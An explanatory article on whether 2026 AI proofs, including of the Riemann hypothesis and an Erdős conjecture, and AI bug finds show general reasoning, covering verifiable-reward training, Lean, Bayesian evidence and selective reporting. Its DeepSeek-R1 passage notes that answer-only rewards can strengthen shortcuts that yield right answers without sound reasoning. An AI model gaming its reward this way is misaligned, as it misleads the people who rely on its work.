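# Do AI-found software bugs and mathematical proofs show general reasoning ability?

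## What "general reasoning" and "pattern matching" mean in this dispute

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, and found thousands of software flaws that people had missed. Sceptics and enthusiasts mostly accept these results, but they disagree about whether the systems can reason in general or have a narrower talent that happens to suit proofs and programs. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it arises because people use "general reasoning" and "pattern matching" to mean quite different things.

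Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, put the question the day after the company OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026. The unreleased model behind them might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence), wrote Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. Or it might be a clever use of Lean, a proof-checking language, and of synthetic data, meaning training examples that computers generate, "with no generality whatsoever". Marcus thought OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. OpenAI's people see less of a puzzle. When one of the company's models disproved an old conjecture in geometry in May, OpenAI (2026) credited a general-purpose model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, said of the same proof that "the model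 is reasoning like a human would", in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

### How the systems work

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its developers train it by having it predict an enormous body of existing text and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. To write an answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. In 2022, researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic when the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to write out intermediate steps without being asked. This text, called the chain of thought, goes back into the model as input, so everything the model writes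 later depends on it.

Most of that training relies on answers that a machine can check. Before reasoning models, developers refined their systems mainly by rewarding responses that people preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many mathematical and programming tasks allow a cheaper and more reliable method, in which a program checks the outcome and issues the reward. Researchers call fields with such checkers verifiable domains.

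*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes the procedure in unusual detail. For each question, the model writes sixteen attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one or, for a coding problem, runs the submitted code against test cases. The training algorithm then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, within limits that stop the model changing too fast. If all sixteen attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

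With this method, the share of problems that DeepSeek's experimental model solved on a single try in a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to go back and re-examine earlier steps. DeepSeek-AI regards these habits as reasoning that emerged without anyone teaching it, and that may be right. But the reward depended only on the final answer and its format, and the company deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning. Such a reward strengthens any habit that produces more right answers, whether the habit is sound deduction or reliance on a cue that happens to go with the right answer. The experimental model also remained weak at writing and open-ended questions, and DeepSeek had to add other kinds of training to produce a model for general use.

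For proofs, the checker is usually Lean. A mathematician's ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but Lean requires a justification for every inference "all the way down to basic axioms and rules", in the words of its creators, de Moura, Kong and colleagues. A small core program, the kernel, makes the final check, and according to the Lean language reference it does nothing else. This division of labour suits AI well because a person, a piece of automation or a language model can propose a proof by any means, and people need to trust only the kernel. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that kernels have had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Mathematicians therefore have reason to run more than one checker, and they did so for the Riemann proof, according to Williams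 (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Software has an older tradition of automatic search. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on generated inputs and checks for signs of a bug. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches an unexplored part of the code, alter it slightly and try again, so their inputs gradually come to resemble valid ones. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) uses the term "bug oracle" for the program that decides whether a run went wrong. A crash is the simplest signal. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, mentions two subtler methods: sanitizers, which add checks that catch errors such as misuse of memory, and differential testing, which compares how several programs handle the same input. Logic bugs, in which a program runs smoothly but breaks its intended rules, are harder to catch. Differential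 testing can expose one if another program exists that should give the same output. But a billing site that shows one customer another customer's invoices does not crash, and there is usually no second version to compare it with. Even when a program does crash, the mistake may be some distance from the place where it fails, as *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating fuzzing, notes.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, repeats its attempts and manages what it remembers. Fuzzing engineers use the same word for the small adapter that feeds inputs to the code under test. A model's harness can greatly affect its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model's best score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games was 62.7% in a minimal harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling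 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an older model. Claims about what a model can do are therefore often claims about the model and its harness together.

### Three senses of general reasoning

Most parties could accept defining general reasoning as the ability to reach sound conclusions by valid steps on unfamiliar problems across many fields. But this definition combines several requirements, and people who stress different ones end up arguing about different things.

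Some people care most about "many fields". They take general reasoning to mean breadth, shown by a record of success on varied tasks. This is mostly what Marcus means. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and then asked where else the method would work. The proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people had built over years, and Marcus expects that library to be of little use in biology, business or robotics. OpenAI is more optimistic about breadth and expects that a model that can sustain a long argument should be useful in physics and medicine too. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, takes a position between them. He expects the methods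 to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which would be a very wide range but would still have a definite limit.

Others care about the "valid steps". In this sense, a system reasons if it follows a process that works regardless of content, so that changing a problem's names, numbers or setting does not change whether the system gets it right. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, found the field's definitions of reasoning vague and sometimes inconsistent, and offered a measurable substitute. It compares the model's next-token probabilities after a prompt *x* with those after *t*(*x*), where *t* is a change that leaves the prompt's logic alone, such as renaming the people in it. If the probabilities never differ by more than some small ε, the model is approximately invariant under that change. For inference, Højer adds that where *y* follows from *x* by a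 logical rule, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ. A perfect logician would have ε and δ equal to zero.

Højer then argues that language models are "statistical pattern matchers" because training them to predict text enforces neither condition. The argument does not fully support that conclusion, since a model's ε and δ could be tiny on the problems that matter even if training does not guarantee it. A program that does long division flawlessly also fits Højer's description of a map from inputs to probabilities. Training on checkable answers weakens the argument further because it rewards correctness directly, though it does not enforce invariance either.

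People also make mistakes in simple reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, soup is on a table and somebody turns on the stove. The correct answer is that the soup gets colder. People often got this wrong, though they did well when the soup was on the stove. Overall, they chose correctly 71% of the time. In a second group of 70, people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same item again, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The models tended to get the same items wrong, though the strongest did better than people (DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%) and resembled them less.

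Studdiford and Lupyan interfered with individual units inside the models and found that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the resemblance to human answers. They could not do the same to people, so the idea that human minds work this way remains an inference from similar errors by people and models. Quick judgements about soup also differ greatly from a written proof, where people can slow down and apply a rule deliberately. Still, if reasoning must be strictly independent of content, a good deal of ordinary human thinking does not qualify. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, sets a more modest standard in Quanta Magazine, which is that a system can "apply an algorithm reliably", whatever one calls it.

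The remaining sense emphasizes "unfamiliar". It comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who was then at Google. Chollet was defining intelligence, not reasoning, but people now use his definition in arguments about both. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is how much skill it gains across a range of tasks from a given amount of priors and experience, adjusted for each task's generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system has built in, and experience is the practice it gets. The definition accounts for both because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough hand-written knowledge or training data, and skill produced that way doesn't show how the system would handle a task its developer never foresaw.

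Generalization difficulty measures how far the test departs from the training situations. Let *T* be the shortest program that performs as well as possible in training, and *S* the shortest program that performs well enough on the test. Write H(*S*) for the length of *S*, and H(*S*|*T*) for the length of the shortest program that turns *T* into *S*. The difficulty is H(*S*|*T*) / H(*S*). It is zero when *T* already passes the test, and close to one when *T* gives almost no help in producing *S*. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly in general, so the formula serves as a guide to what to look for.

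Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. In 2019 Chollet judged that deep-learning systems were capable only of local generalization, meaning they could handle new examples of a task they had practised heavily. That description fits recent systems less well. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of a test Chollet proposed in the same paper, come without instructions, and players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and by November its successor had a score of 100% in ARC Prize's table of results. ARC Prize calls this progress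 towards generalization but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Counting actions also measures only the experience a model needs inside a game, and leaves out its vast prior training, which Chollet's definition would include.

### Three senses of pattern matching

Sceptics use "pattern matching" to mean producing an answer based on resemblance to stored examples, without applying a method that would work regardless of resemblance. This term, too, covers several things, some of which would be stronger evidence against general reasoning than others.

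The crudest form of pattern matching is lookup, in which the system has stored the question, or a very similar one, and returns the stored answer. Chollet describes a table that matches each new input to the most similar stored input. Given unlimited examples, such a table could "solve" any video game without understanding it.

Recombination is more capable because it lets a system handle new arrangements of pieces it has already met. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines this precisely for artificial tasks. If two fragments have led to the same results in the contexts they share, a model may substitute one for the other in a new context. The model can then handle cases beyond the examples in memory, but only those it can reach through such substitutions. The paper distinguishes this from generalization that uses properties of the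 operations themselves, or that reuses an operation appearing in several places. "Approximate retrieval", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's account of reasoning models, is a similar idea.

A shortcut is a different failing, in which the system relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer but doesn't make it right, as when an image classifier recognises animals by texture. Shortcuts can work even on inputs that resemble nothing in memory, as long as the correlation holds. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and colleagues found reasoning models using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" to pass a benchmark of visual analogies, according to Quanta Magazine. The objection that a model used shortcuts is serious when the output is a single number or a multiple-choice answer. It is much weaker against a finished proof, because every line has to follow from earlier ones and no correlation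 can make an invalid line valid. A model may still use shortcuts to guess which line to try next, as human mathematicians do.

### A lookup table, a chess engine and a student

A table of every product up to 100 × 100 shows how far apart these senses are. It makes no errors within its range, and its answers don't depend on how the surrounding problem is phrased, so it would pass Højer's tests with ε and δ at zero. But it only looks up stored answers, and it has none for 101 × 7. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to establish a general process, and a fair test has to use problems whose answers the system could not have stored.

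A classic chess engine such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is almost the opposite case. It searches through possible moves and replies by fixed rules, and the search works even on positions that have never occurred in a recorded game. Its central method is not pattern matching in any of the three senses. Yet it plays only chess and acquires no new skills, so it has a valid process without breadth or learning. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, as "brute force in a special-purpose way". If the comparison is apt, the complaint is that the system is narrow. Critics often treat this as the same complaint as saying that the system merely retrieved something, but the two are hard to reconcile.

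A proof can recombine known techniques and still be reasoning. Suppose a student who has learned proof by induction from sums of numbers is asked whether L-shaped pieces of three squares can cover a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ chessboard with one square missing. The student splits the board into quarters, places one piece across the centre so that each quarter has exactly one square missing or already covered, and repeats the argument on each quarter. This is recombination, because the technique came from a textbook. It is also reasoning by any ordinary standard, because the student had to see that the technique fits and make each step hold. OpenAI describes its geometry result in much the same way, saying that the ideas were familiar to specialists in algebraic number theory but that their relevance to distances in the plane was a surprise.

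A small change to the question would show whether the student understands the method. If the missing square is put back, the task becomes impossible because the number of squares is no longer divisible by three. A student who understands the method will notice that the argument fails for the smallest board, while one who goes by resemblance will write out the same induction just as confidently.

### Who means what

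Marcus can therefore accept every step of a machine's proof and still deny generality, because his denial is about other fields. Kambhampati says "we are in wondrous times" about the mathematics, but he doubts the process and does not believe that the models are carrying out the steps they write down. ARC Prize grants that a model learns unfamiliar games with less experience than people need, but does not call it general because its abilities are not broad enough. Bubeck's remark about human-like reasoning is also about process, though the evidence offered for it is mostly the result itself and an edited summary of the chain of thought. Aaronson uses "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021, in a headline about the Riemann hypothesis. The joke works against anyone who thinks the systems only repeat what they have read, but it does not affect Marcus's position.

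The senses are related in practice. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason", partly out of concern for breadth. When Lean or a test suite can catch mistakes, a user doesn't need to know how the model got its answer. In a legal dispute or a diagnosis there may be no such check, and the user then has to rely mostly on the quality of the process.

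## When a discovery counts as evidence of an ability

A computer can check a proof and confirm that a theorem is true, but how strongly the proof supports a claim about the ability of the system that wrote it depends on how easily a less capable system could have written it. If a system with a narrow talent would have succeeded about as often as a general reasoner, the success gives no reason to think the system is one rather than the other, however famous the theorem.

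### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Call the hypothesis that a system has general reasoning G, a narrower rival N, and the observed result E. Then

P(G | E) / P(N | E) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | N)]

where P(G | E) means the probability of G given E. The left side is the odds on G after the result, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the result is under G than under N. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

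Suppose somebody gives general reasoning a probability of 0.2 and the narrower explanation 0.8, so the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose a general reasoner would have a 0.1 chance of solving a certain open problem, and a narrow system would have a 0.01 chance. Somebody names the problem, and the system tries it and succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and the probability of general reasoning rises to about 0.71.

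Now suppose the developer tried 300 such problems and we learn only that the system solved at least one, perhaps with the same proof as before. A general reasoner would almost certainly have solved at least one. But a narrow system would also do so about 95% of the time, because its probability of failing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.05, which raises the probability of general reasoning only from 0.2 to 0.21.

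A full count of successes and failures would be far more informative. Each success multiplies the odds of general reasoning by 10, and each failure multiplies them by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, so the results favour general reasoning only if the success rate is above about 4%. Twelve solutions out of 300 would slightly favour it, while one solution and 299 failures would be overwhelming evidence against it.

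The 0.01 matters most here, but nobody knows its real value, which also depends on the alternative to general reasoning being considered. A system that only looked up stored answers would have almost no chance of proving an open conjecture, so even one genuine proof is very strong evidence against lookup. But a system that was superb at anything with an automatic checker, and poor elsewhere, would prove theorems about as often as a general reasoner. The ratio would then be close to 1, and another hundred theorems would not change it much. The second possibility that Marcus raised in October, a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, is an alternative of this kind. Distinguishing such a system from a general reasoner requires results that one would be more likely to produce than the other, and those mostly lie outside mathematics.

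### Hidden failures

A case similar to the 300-problem one arose in August 2026, when OpenAI released what its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls "a selection of ten results". The company estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many problems had cost a similar amount and gone unsolved.

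Later that month the number theorist Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get its ten successes, and thought this within the expected range. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), calculated a success rate of about 2% and found the achievement "a lot less shiny". But both numbers behind that rate are uncertain. The 500 is hearsay, and a commenter on Persiflage's blog had heard that OpenAI also had many unreleased results, which would put the number of successes above ten. Even 2% would be a remarkable rate for a human mathematician on problems that had resisted specialists for years. Nobody could say whether it was a good rate for a general reasoner or a normal one for a narrow system run at low cost and large scale.

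Mathematicians soon asked laboratories for better records. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI, drew on more than 600 survey replies. It recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once state how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. The group also wants each result to come with the prompts, a summary of the chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost.

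A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released its much larger batch. Marcus, writing the next day and "in extreme haste" before a flight, listed what was missing:

- the procedure, including whether the model wrote each proof in one go for Lean to verify or went back and forth;
- the model's architecture;
- the failure rate;
- the training, including any synthetic data.

The complaint about the failure rate was wrong, or at least out of date. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release included statistics on the number of attempted problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Both rates are above the break-even point in the example, though the example's numbers are invented and real problems are not equally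 hard. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. Rates that far apart mean little unless we know how OpenAI picked the problems, since picking easier ones could raise the rate.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But the company published the prompts for only ten results, along with short summaries of the model's attempts at them. One of the most striking results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to rule them out, did not come from that procedure.

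The complaint is valid for architecture and training, because both directly affect the unknown 0.01, a narrow system's chance of success. If OpenAI had trained the model on millions of machine-generated proofs, that chance would be much higher than if the mathematical ability had emerged from broad training, and the same 372 results would be weaker evidence of general reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Publishing every failure would not help them, because a failure rate is informative only when one knows what rate each hypothesis predicts.

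### Many results from one method

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several successes is valid only if, under each hypothesis, one success doesn't make the next more likely. In that case, ten successes with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of ten billion. But suppose two problems can be solved with the same trick, and any system that has found the trick for the first will solve the second nine times out of ten, whether or not it reasons generally. The second success is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so its ratio is 1, and the combined ratio for the two successes is still 10 rather than 100.

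The October results overlap in this way. One paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof that no such algorithm exists depends on two other new results in the same release, and that four other papers cite the result on the zeta function. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. The trick appears in the solutions to two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart".

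Sauer was stunned, and did not mean this as a criticism. Mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks each. Because the two proofs share a trick, they are not fully independent tests. But noticing that the trick fits two such distant problems is harder than applying it twice to similar ones, so it is stronger evidence of ability.

The results are also linked more deeply, because they all came from one model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a system whose training began on 28 August had solved more than 100 open problems by 21 September. A single fact about how OpenAI trained it could help explain all of those solutions. The number of results rules out luck, and their spread across most areas of mathematics rules out a trick that works in only one area, but the release does not provide 372 separate reasons to believe in general reasoning.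 Similarly, if a model has learned to spot one kind of missing length check in software, the thousandth flaw it finds this way adds very little evidence beyond the first ten.

### Problems named in advance

The obvious way to prevent selective reporting is to choose the problems before AI attempts them. The research group Epoch AI has done this with a list of 68 problems, none of which had a known solution in August. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about the Riemann hypothesis in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He concedes that before the hypothesis was proved, one could reasonably ask whether AI was "selectively picking off famous math problems" that happened to suit it. But for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more often than any other problem, as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could have chosen it afterwards because a machine had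 found it easy.

This is a good answer to the worry about selection, and it puts the proof closer to the first case in the worked example than to the second, though not quite level with the first. A fixed target still allows many unreported attempts, by one laboratory or several, and with enough attempts even a poor method may eventually succeed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge also guided Claude, Anthropic's model, for months, so the success was not the model's alone.

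The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is an intermediate case. The problem asks whether equations for fluid flow can break down, and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. OpenAI also had agents working on others from the list, and moved them to Navier–Stokes when it began to look promising. The company therefore chose its target along the way, but from a short public list written by someone else, which weakens the evidence much less than choosing from a long private list would. If it had tried all six of the problems then open, and each had the same chances as in the example, the likelihood ratio for solving at least one would be about 8.

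People also cite their own surprise as evidence. A week before the Riemann proof, the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s, although Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. Such surprise reflects how improbable the proof seemed overall, not which hypothesis made it more probable. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance under either hypothesis would surprise everyone without changing the odds between them.

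### Chess and Deep Blue

A problem named in advance may not test what people think it tests. Chess, which people had also named in advance, is the standard cautionary example. Strong players seemed to rely on planning, judgement and a feel for the position, and there are far too many possible games for anyone to calculate them all. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent.

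Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned for chess with help from grandmasters. In terms of Bayes' rule, people had expected such a victory to be overwhelming evidence of general intelligence because they put the chance of a narrow system becoming champion close to zero. With fast enough hardware, that chance turned out to be high. They were right about how humans play chess, but they wrongly assumed that there was no other way to play it well.

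Marcus thinks the Riemann proof is another case of this, an amazing feat that "didn't generalize to all that much else". The comparison has some merit. Like chess, mathematics has exact rules that a machine can enforce, and the proof also drew on resources built for mathematics alone. When a human writes a very long valid proof, it is excellent evidence of understanding. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) observe that no mathematician could have produced an enormously complicated proof without first grasping the main ideas. An AI can produce one without that understanding, much as a computer in 1997 played strong chess without having general intelligence.

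The "brute force" half of the chess analogy is the weaker one. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, and a program can score the position each one leads to. A mathematician can introduce any definition or intermediate claim at any point, and Lean can confirm a finished step but can't measure how close an unfinished argument is to its goal. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took very roughly one to twenty million tokens, while Deep Blue examined twenty million positions in a tenth of a second. Tokens and chess positions are different units, but that many tokens leaves little room for trying things blindly. The Navier–Stokes effort was much larger and is easier to describe as massive search. Its agents exchanged 4.9 million messages across all the problems OpenAI attempted.

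One could see from Deep Blue's design that its ability was narrow. Claude also writes software and answers questions about law and cookery, so anyone arguing that its ability in number theory is narrow needs evidence about its performance in other areas. This range doesn't prove that whatever makes Claude good at number theory also makes it good at the other tasks.

De Toffoli and Duede reject the comparison for another reason. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and they reply that mathematics isn't a game that somebody wins. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians want new concepts, good questions, links between distant areas and proofs that people can understand and build on. De Toffoli and Duede are arguing against the idea that AI has finished off mathematics, but their point also applies to what a proof shows about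 ability. Beating the world champion is about as complete a success as chess allows, whereas proving a theorem exercises only part of what mathematicians do. Even a long run of impressive theorems would therefore leave much of mathematical ability untested.

A discovery's usefulness has little bearing on whether it counts as evidence of an ability, because a theorem with no applications can take as much reasoning to prove as a profitable one. Marcus notes that Deep Blue did not change the world and that the Riemann proof hardly moved Anthropic's share price. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results and thinks that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses.

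### Moving the goalposts

To enthusiasts, the appeal to Deep Blue can sound like one more excuse for moving the goalposts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz recalls that language models used to be strangely bad at mathematics and that "people used to gloat about that".

1. Sceptics treated mathematics as a test of reasoning and held the models' failures against them.
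2. The models now succeed at mathematics far harder than anything in the original test.
3. The sceptics still deny that the models have general reasoning.
4. The only thing that has changed the sceptics' standard is that the models met it.

If all four are true, the sceptics are protecting a conclusion and no result would persuade them.

The first premise treats the people who gloated over the models' failures and the people who object now as the same group, which they may not be. A sceptic may also point out, correctly, that failing at arithmetic can show a lack of reasoning even if succeeding doesn't prove its presence, just as failing an eye test shows that someone can't drive safely but passing doesn't show that they can. Success can still be evidence of general reasoning without proving it. If a narrow system is more likely to fail than a general reasoner, the general reasoner must be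 more likely to succeed, because the probabilities of success and failure add up to one. Anyone who counted the failures against the models therefore has to count the successes in their favour.

A sceptic can consistently treat an AI's early failures as strong evidence against general reasoning and its first successes as only weak evidence for it. Suppose a general reasoner would solve a school word problem 99% of the time and a narrow system 50% of the time. A failure then favours the narrow system by 50 to 1, while a success favours general reasoning by only about 2 to 1. Discounting successes becomes harder to justify as the problems solved become ones that a narrow system should find nearly impossible.

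Sceptics like Marcus accept the third premise, and they accept the second at least when a skilled mathematician is involved, so the argument depends on the fourth. Marcus has a decent defence there, since he says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than in other fields. Critics had also applied the standard behind the October complaints before the open conjectures were settled. The Decoder reported that when an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems in 2025, critics objected that the company had not disclosed the model's architecture or training data, and doubted that the result would carry over to other fields.

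Deep Blue also shows why changing a standard can be legitimate. When people learn that a narrow method can pass a test, they should stop treating the test as proof of general ability. It is unfair, though, for a sceptic to find a new reason to dismiss every success without ever saying beforehand what would count. Marcus's view can be proved wrong, because the comparison with Deep Blue would fail if the same systems did comparably well at open-ended problems in biology or business, where nothing like Lean exists.

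## What AI systems have proved

OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, announced that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists Erdős's problems on a website, where "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*), and Weil deleted it. An earlier post by the mathematician Mark Sellke had accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

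Two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake at Christmas. They used GPT-5.2 to prove Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model made little headway when told that nobody knew the answer, so the pair worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. Price then had a fresh copy of the chatbot criticise each attempted proof, and repeated this until the proof seemed to work. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Barreto confirmed the logic with Aristotle, a formal proof tool from the company Harmonic, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

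Google DeepMind tried the list more systematically and reported how many problems it had attempted. In January its researchers ran Gemini on 700 conjectures marked as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in old papers. In May another DeepMind team reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each.

### Unit distances in the plane

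On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. It concerns a 1946 question about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface.

Placing *n* points one unit apart along a line gives *n* − 1 pairs at unit distance. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and two points share each pair. Erdős found that a grid gives more pairs if a longer distance is treated as the unit. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has sixteen others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give each point more such neighbours, but they are larger and need a larger grid. The best choice gives about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs, where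 C is a constant. The term C/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, though very slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would fall below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough. The model disproved this by showing that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*. Its proof gave no value for δ, but OpenAI reports that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works. With that value, the number of points must grow by a factor of about 10⁷¹ for the guaranteed number of pairs per point to rise tenfold, so nobody was likely to discover the effect by drawing examples.

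The construction draws on algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary fractions and how numbers factorize in them. The grid point (*a*, *b*) corresponds to the number *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers, and some ordinary primes split into smaller factors among them, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero, so moving any point 3/5 across and 4/5 up moves it exactly one unit. Other primes that split give more one-unit moves, but each adds a new denominator, so the grid has to become finer.

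The model got around this by replacing the Gaussian integers with an infinite sequence of larger number systems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a prime such as 101, and a sequence of number systems in which it splits into more and more factors. In a system of size *f*, it splits into *f* pairs.
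2. Combine factors from these pairs and divide, much as with 5 above, to get numbers of size exactly 1. The number of combinations grows exponentially with *f*, while the denominator stays a fixed power of 101.
3. Some combinations don't correspond to an actual number in the system. Limit this loss by taking the systems from an infinite class field tower, a sequence whose complexity grows slowly enough. Number theorists already knew from Golod–Shafarevich theory that such towers exist.
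4. Take a bounded batch of numbers from the system and plot them in the plane. Adding one of the size-1 numbers to a point often lands on another point of the batch, exactly one unit away.

The batch has at most A^*f* points and at least B^*f*/2 unit-distance pairs, where A and B are constants and B is slightly larger than A. As *f* grows, the exponent approaches log B / log A, which is greater than 1. In the mathematicians' worked example it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

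OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the presentation with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The model's chain of thought included the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look." The original argument was needlessly complicated because it used many primes, and Sawin later saw that one was enough. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof by reading it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that a human's paper with this result would have deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

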